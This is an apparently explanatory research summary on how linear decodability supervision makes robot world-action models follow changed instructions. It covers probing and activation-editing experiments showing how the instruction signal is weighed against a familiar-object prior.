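The method grew out of a comparison between two versions of OpenWAM, a world-action model built on the Wan video generator. The released version mostly repeats familiar tasks. To make it follow instructions, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned it on simulated scenes in which the robot demonstrates different tasks from the same starting state. The average probe accuracies of 51.5% and 77.5% on image tokens come from the released and fine-tuned versions, respectively. Each is an average over 270 linear probes, at nine points in each of the 30 layers. In the fine-tuned version, 91 of these probes reached 90% accuracy, compared with none in the released version.

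The 77.5% is somewhat inflated because the probed scenes came from the fine-tuning data. On separate scenes, probe accuracy averaged 51.4% for the released version and 65.9% for a version with less fine-tuning. The released version completed 7.2% of the requests there, while the less fine-tuned version completed 44.9%. The policy tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher probe accuracy, even after adjusting for the difference between the two versions, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.045). The correlation was not significant within either version alone.

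Fine-tuning on new demonstrations could have improved the probes and the behaviour separately. Linear decodability supervision (LDS) therefore uses the probe as a training loss. It adds linear heads at layers 9, 19 and 29. Each head reads one image token at a time, divides the token's patch into a 4 × 4 grid, and gives each cell a score z, which should be positive if the cell shows the requested object. Like the probes, the heads depend on earlier layers to match the instruction to the object.

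Let tᵢ be the share of cell i that the requested object covers. The loss for that object is

L(target) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ)) / Σᵢ tᵢ,

which is small when the scores on the object are high. The losses for the other candidate objects and for the background have the same form with the sign of z reversed, so they reward low scores. Each head then minimises

L(head) = 0.5 · L(target) + 0.45 · L(other) + 0.05 · L.

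The background gets little weight because a head can tell objects from background without reading the instruction. For 1,024 training steps, the policy's total loss is its usual loss plus 0.25 times the average loss over the three heads.

The usual loss still uses the original demonstrations, while the heads' loss uses first frames paired with alternative instructions and a mask of the object that each instruction names. At the table with two cups, the training data would contain the same picture twice, with the red cup marked for one instruction and the green cup for the other. The only recorded movement would still be the one to the red cup. The team discards the heads after training.

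LDS therefore adds information about which pixels an alternative instruction refers to. These labels are easier to get than new demonstrations, because nobody has to rebuild the scene and operate the robot again.

### Results for three policies

The team applied LDS to three WAMs and tested them on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of new requests in familiar scenes. The table gives percentages before and after LDS.

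| Policy | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes original task instead | Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 14.4 → 90.3 | 5.1 → 65.1 | 80.9 → 11.4 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | 37.3 → 89.2 | 23.5 → 74.6 | 60.5 → 12.3 | 96.0 → 96.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 32.0 → 59.3 | 12.3 → 29.8 | 48.1 → 28.9 | 89.0 → 88.2 |

OpenWAM and InternW0-Δ clearly switched from the familiar object to the requested one. An extra loss can also help as a general regulariser, so *VLAFlow* controlled for this by shuffling its auxiliary descriptions. Ji and colleagues report no similar control with masks on the wrong objects, but general regularisation would be unlikely to redirect the arm so consistently.

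The heads had received labels for most of the requests used in these tests. The labels covered 46 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, usually in three of the 50 starting arrangements. To test generalisation, the team trained new versions without labels from seven of the 24 scenes. In those seven scenes and a few other unlabelled tasks, OpenWAM completed 49.6% of the requests, compared with 66.9% for labelled tasks in new arrangements. InternW0-Δ completed 67.7%, compared with 79.1%.

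The ability to match instructions to objects thus carried over to scenes without labels, though less reliably. In these scenes, OpenWAM still completed the original task in 32.0% of trials, compared with 4.8% for labelled tasks in new arrangements. The estimates for these scenes are also imprecise because they cover only 14 tasks. Adjusted for the mix of tasks, the 95% interval for OpenWAM's success rate is about 31% to 68%.

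The gains also depended on the kind of scene. On LangGap, which varies requests more systematically, InternW0-Δ's average success rose from 37.5% to 71.4%, but its success in the Goal scenes fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.2%. The original training data for those scenes already require the policy to read the instruction, so LDS may have had less to correct. In the Long scenes of LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM touched the requested object in 64.2% of trials after LDS, but it still completed the original task (43.8%) more often than the requested one (31.4%).

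### A possible case of decodability without control

LingBot-VA received the same supervision but changed much less than OpenWAM. When the user asked for a different object in the Object scenes of LIBERO-CF, LingBot-VA's success rose only from 0% to 0.4%. Its gripper touched the requested object in 9.4% of trials, up from 7.0%, and touched the original object about as often as before. In the same test, OpenWAM's contact with the requested object rose from 1.6% to 97.6%.

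The paper gives no accuracy for LingBot-VA's heads, so they may have failed to learn the task. If the heads did mark the right object in these scenes, this would be a direct example of supervised information that doesn't control the arm. Running them on the test scenes and comparing their output with the arm's path would distinguish the two explanations.

Supervising the heads can change LingBot-VA's actions. In picking tasks on RoboTwin-IF, the team's own simulated benchmark, LDS raised the rate at which LingBot-VA touched the requested object from 10.0% to 88.4%. Success rose only from 4.8% to 34.8%, so most of the remaining failures came after the gripper had touched the right object.

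In placement tasks, LDS even made LingBot-VA worse at grasping. The share of episodes with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%, and overall success fell from 14.4% to 13.2%. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the model's video and action parts share some weights, so training one disturbs the other. That could explain the lost grasps, but not the failures in the Object scenes, where the arm seldom reached the right object.

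### Buttons and puzzle pieces

The real-robot tests used a two-armed robot and demonstrations with deliberate shortcuts. In one task, the robot faced a red, a green and a blue button, but it pressed the red one in all 677 demonstrations. In testing, the team asked for green five times and blue five times. In the other task, the robot had to put a named vegetable-shaped piece into its slot. The demonstrations followed fixed orders, so the remaining pieces largely revealed which one came next. The table gives successes out of ten trials.

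| Policy | Button, before LDS | Button, after LDS | Piece, before LDS | Piece, after LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| InternW0-Δ | 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| LingBot-VA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A change from 0 to 10 successes is too large to attribute to chance. But ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability.

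Both tasks mainly required the robot to redirect a skill it already had, so LDS did not have to teach it a new way of moving. Pressing a green button takes much the same movement as pressing a red one, and the training data included demonstrations for all five kinds of puzzle piece.

The appendix describes how the team labelled the buttons, masking the red one as the target and the other two as wrong answers, but doesn't state outright that they also paired these pictures with requests for green and blue. If every request had been for red, a head could have marked the red button without using the instruction. The training presumably included the other colours, since the method depends on such pairs.

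### Grounding losses without alternative instructions

Other auxiliary losses also teach a policy where its target is, but use only the instruction that belongs to each recording. *A³-VLA* (2026) derives its labels from the robot's own movements. It looks for image patches that stay still until the gripper makes contact and then change, and a segmentation model extends this region to the other frames. Let mᵢ be the share of the instruction tokens' attention to the image that falls on patch i, averaged over those tokens. One of its losses is

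L = [max(0, 0.25 − Σᵢ mᵢ)]²,

where the sum covers the target region. The penalty disappears once a quarter of that attention falls on the target. A second loss does the same for the robot-state token and the robot's own image. A third pulls the target's activations towards those of the instruction and pushes the rest of the image away.

With all three losses, π0 succeeded in 64% of trials on VLABench, a simulated benchmark, compared with 47% without them. Removing the first loss lowered success to 52%. Removing the second or third lowered it only to 60% or 61%. With 50 episodes in each of five task groups, these smaller drops could be due to chance. Attention from the instruction to the target therefore seems to matter most.

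This doesn't show that the policy relies more on its instructions. If every recording at a table takes the red cup, the first loss rewards attention to the red cup but provides no training signal for attending elsewhere when the instruction says "green". It could even strengthen the shortcut of choosing the object from the scene alone. The main experiments never change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. In one encouraging real-robot result, success at picking a specified bottle rose from 25% to 75% over 20 trials.

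*DobotTrack* (2026), a system for following a person, compares several kinds of target label. Classifying the person's rough position and distance helped the policy about as much as drawing a box around them. Masks worked better, and masks combined with boxes raised success to 63.7%. More precise location labels may therefore help, but the comparison only measures tracking and doesn't test what happens when the instruction changes.

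Unlike *A³-VLA*, LDS pairs one picture with several instructions, each with its own target. That seems the most likely reason it changes how the policy responds to new requests. Training the same heads on the recorded instructions alone would test this, but Ji and colleagues do not report that experiment.

### Deriving the two signals

To explain the results, Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete inside the policy. One marks the object the policy usually takes, and the other marks the object named in the instruction.

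In the example with two cups, the policy usually takes the red one. Let x(green | "red") be the average activation of the patches that show the green cup when the instruction asks for red. The proposed model is

x(green | "green") = v_green + I

x(red | "green") = v_red + P

x(green | "red") = v_green

x(red | "red") = v_red + P + I.

Here v is the part that depends on the cup's appearance. The prior signal P belongs to the red cup under both instructions, while the instruction signal I moves to whichever cup the user requests. Subtracting the red cup's activation from the green cup's gives

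Δ("green") = v_green − v_red − P + I

Δ("red") = v_green − v_red − P − I.

Half the difference between these two lines isolates the instruction signal, and half their sum gives everything that stays the same:

I = [Δ("green") − Δ("red")] / 2

U = [Δ("green") + Δ("red")] / 2 = v_green − v_red − P.

The picture is identical in both runs, so I contains only effects of the instruction. Effects that are equal for both cups also cancel out. U mixes the prior signal with the difference in the cups' appearance, and this method can't separate the two. The calculation works for any set of activations, so obtaining I and U doesn't confirm that the network attaches such marks to objects.

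The same notation suggests why LDS strengthens I. A linear head with weights w has to score the green cup higher when the user asks for green, and the red cup higher when the user asks for red:

w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0.

Together, these conditions require w·I > |w·U|. Training can meet them by making I larger. But it could also set the head's weights so that w·U is zero and leave the network's activations as they were. An experiment therefore has to measure whether training amplifies I.

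### Editing the policy without training it

The team first tested the proposed competition by editing the activations at layer 8 of the released OpenWAM, with its weights frozen. They used 132 LIBERO-CF scenes with two candidate objects each.

One edit added 32 times the scene's own I to the patches of the requested object. The other edit took the average direction of U over many scenes, subtracted 64 units along it from the requested object's patches, and added 64 units along it to the other object's patches, to move the prior signal to the requested object. The table gives completed tasks, with one trial per scene and instruction. The third column covers the 36 scenes whose layouts received no labels during LDS.

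| Version of OpenWAM | Changed request, all 132 scenes | Changed request, 36 scenes without labels | Original request, 132 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 5 | 2 | 132 |
| Instruction signal amplified | 70 | 17 | 132 |
| Prior-associated direction moved | 67 | 11 | 131 |
| Trained with LDS | 77 | 13 | 131 |

Success on changed requests rose from 3.8% to 53.0% with the first edit and to 50.8% with the second. Both edits came close to LDS without any training, and the policy could still do its original tasks.

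This is good evidence that marking an object's patches can redirect the arm, but weaker evidence that the policy was already using its own instruction signal. The edits used exact masks from the simulator, updated each time the policy planned its next movements, so the experimenters gave the network the requested object's location. The second edit used the same direction in every scene, so only the mask identified the requested object.

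The first edit was also large. The average length of I was between 5.6 and 6.9 in the two groups of scenes, and that of U was between 69 and 76. Multiplying I by 32 therefore produced a vector about 180 to 220 long, more than twice the length of U. As in the toy model of the two cups, where a large enough boost reverses the choice, an edit of this size shows that later layers can respond to the signal, but not how much they used it at its natural strength.

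The reported conditions also lack a control that adds a random vector of the same size to the same patches. That control matters because the arm responded to vectors in several directions. In a related test on the first movements, adding a vector along the trained head's own weights also drew the arm towards the marked object. So the policy might be responding partly to any patches with unusually strong activations.

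### What training changed

The measurements before and after LDS avoid some of these problems, because the trained network produces the activations itself. The table covers layer 8 in the 36 scenes without labels. The last two rows use a "read direction", the team's estimate of the direction in the activations that affects the arm's choice. Positive values favour the newly requested object and negative values the familiar one.

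| Measurement at layer 8 | Before LDS | After LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Length of average I | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Length of average U | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| I along the read direction | +2.8 | +12.8 |
| U along the read direction | −9.5 | −5.5 |

When the user asks for the unfamiliar object, the two signals add up to U + I. Along the read direction, this total is −6.7 before training and +7.3 afterwards, so the balance moves from the familiar object to the requested one. These numbers fit the idea of an outvoted signal well. But amplification explains only part of the change, because U also lost over 40% of its size along the read direction while its total length barely changed.

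Ji and colleagues conclude that LDS mainly strengthens an existing signal, since the average I points in nearly the same direction before and after training (cosine similarity 0.90). But the average I has a length of 14.1 after training, so its component perpendicular to the original direction is about 6 units long, which is longer than the original vector. Some of that component may be error in estimating such a short original vector, but training could also have added something new and useful.

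A transplant experiment shows most clearly how supervising the heads changed the arm's movements. The team ran the released model, replaced its layer-8 activations for the first camera frame with those of the trained model, and let the released model's later layers finish the computation. They scored how far the first 32 commands moved towards the requested object and away from the other one. The transplant recovered 98% of the trained model's advantage in scenes from labelled layouts and 88% in the others. Transplants at layer 3 or 4 recovered at most 31% in scenes from labelled layouts and 1% in the others.

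So the later layers of the released model could already use a clear mark on the requested object, and LDS trained the earlier layers to provide one. This explains how the heads could redirect the arm without a demonstration for the new request. The result may not hold for every policy, because another network's later layers may not respond to the direction that its head strengthens.

In the transplant, the unadapted layers did almost as well as LDS once they received the trained activations, at least in the first movements. This also casts doubt on part of the paper's suggested explanation for why LDS outperforms the edits, which is that its later layers can adapt to the changed activations. The trained activations may provide a better signal than the old activations multiplied by 32.

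Increased attention to language does not seem to be the cause. After LDS, OpenWAM's image tokens attended about 17% more to the words that distinguish one instruction from another. In the version that learned to follow instructions from new demonstrations, this attention fell by about 21%. Both versions became more selective about which object's patches attended to those words.

### Unused or outvoted

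Ji and colleagues say their findings challenge the view, which they attribute to Jiang and colleagues, that encoded target information does not contribute to behaviour. Jiang and colleagues claim less than that, since they leave the cause of the failure open and probe instruction tokens, not image tokens. The two sets of results are compatible.

It is still unclear whether a mark on the green cup has no effect on the arm or has an effect that is outweighed by a stronger pull towards the red cup. Success rates can look the same in both cases.

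Small changes around the signal's natural strength should show the difference. An experimenter could add αI to the requested object's patches, increasing α from −1, which removes the signal, through 0, which leaves it unchanged. If the arm's first movements shift steadily towards the requested object between −1 and 0, the policy uses the signal. If the movements don't change until α reaches 10 or 20, the policy responds only to abnormally large values. The score from the transplant experiment would be sensitive enough for this test, since it predicts well which object the robot grasps first.

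Patching between two ordinary runs also keeps signals at their natural strength. Ji and colleagues did this with Motus, another WAM, using sets of instructions that differed in one word. In 81 of 87 sets, they found no reliable difference in behaviour between the instructions. In the other six, copying the video part's activations from one run into a second shifted the second run's actions almost completely to those of the first. This demonstrates that the actions causally depend on those activations in cases where the instruction already worked. All six sets concerned spatial descriptions or the choice of arm, so they provide little evidence about cases where the policy ignores a request for a different object.

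*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using original and corrupted instructions. In GR00T N1.7, sensitivity to the instruction was mainly in early cross-attention layers, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. This helps locate where language influences the action, but sensitivity alone doesn't show which object the language favours.

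Another approach is to remove the stronger signal and test whether the weaker one then determines the action. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did this with π0.5 in scenes where the requested object had moved from its training position. The policy's object-name tokens attended to the new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The study cut one of two routes from the instruction to the action, without amplifying anything, and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object.

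| Route cut in π0.5 | Reaches the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image tokens reading the instruction | 0 |
| Action tokens reading the instruction directly | 64 |

The fall to 0 could partly reflect damage to the network, but damage is unlikely to explain the rise to 64. The image tokens already carried information that directed the arm to the right place, but the direct route overrode it and directed the arm to the old one.

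The competing influence here was a location the policy had memorised for the instruction, rather than a habit tied to the scene, so the result is not conclusive for OpenWAM. Even with that influence removed, the arm missed the moved object in 136 of 200 episodes. With π0, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object. π0's object-name tokens did not follow the object either, so the policy may have had no useful signal to act on even after the cuts.
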